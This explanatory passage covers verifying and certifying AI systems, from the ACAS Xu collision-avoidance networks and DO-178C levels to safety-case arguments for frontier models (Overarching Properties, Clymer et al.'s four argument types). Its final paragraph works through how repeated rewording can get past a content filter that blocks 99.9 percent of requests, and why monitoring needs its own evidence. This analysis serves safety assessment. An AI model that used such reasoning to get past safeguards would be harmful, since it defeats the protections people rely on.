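The savings should be greatest where a specification already exists. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, replace a large table of collision-avoidance advice, so engineers can compare a network's answers with the table. Verification tools can now prove or disprove the standard properties of these networks in minutes. Proving that a network matches the table wherever it matters could replace much of the testing.

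The largest benefit of proofs might be making certification possible rather than cheaper. Developers currently have no agreed route to approval at Levels A and B, however much they spend. If proofs led authorities to open one, functions that can't be certified today could be, even if each project cost more than a Level C project does now.

### Arguing that a frontier model is safe

The most capable general-purpose AI models have no narrow operating domain and no complete specification, so it is hard to write a list of objectives for them like the one in DO-178C. Some researchers instead propose a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and railway engineers have used safety cases for decades, and UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, is built around one.

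The FAA and NASA support a related method for aircraft, called Overarching Properties. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves that way under foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail. Luettig and colleagues applied the method and found several defeaters in the machine learning behind ADIMA.

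*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for the safety of a frontier model. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

A safety case based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities stops working as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A cybersecurity safety case for Astra would therefore have to rely mainly on safeguards and limits on access.

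Test results for safeguards need careful reading, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 percent of harmful requests in a test. If each new wording had an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 wordings would succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Real attackers learn from each failure, so they may do better. A developer might answer that it would detect and block the account long before the thousandth attempt, but the safety case would need separate evidence that its monitoring can do this.
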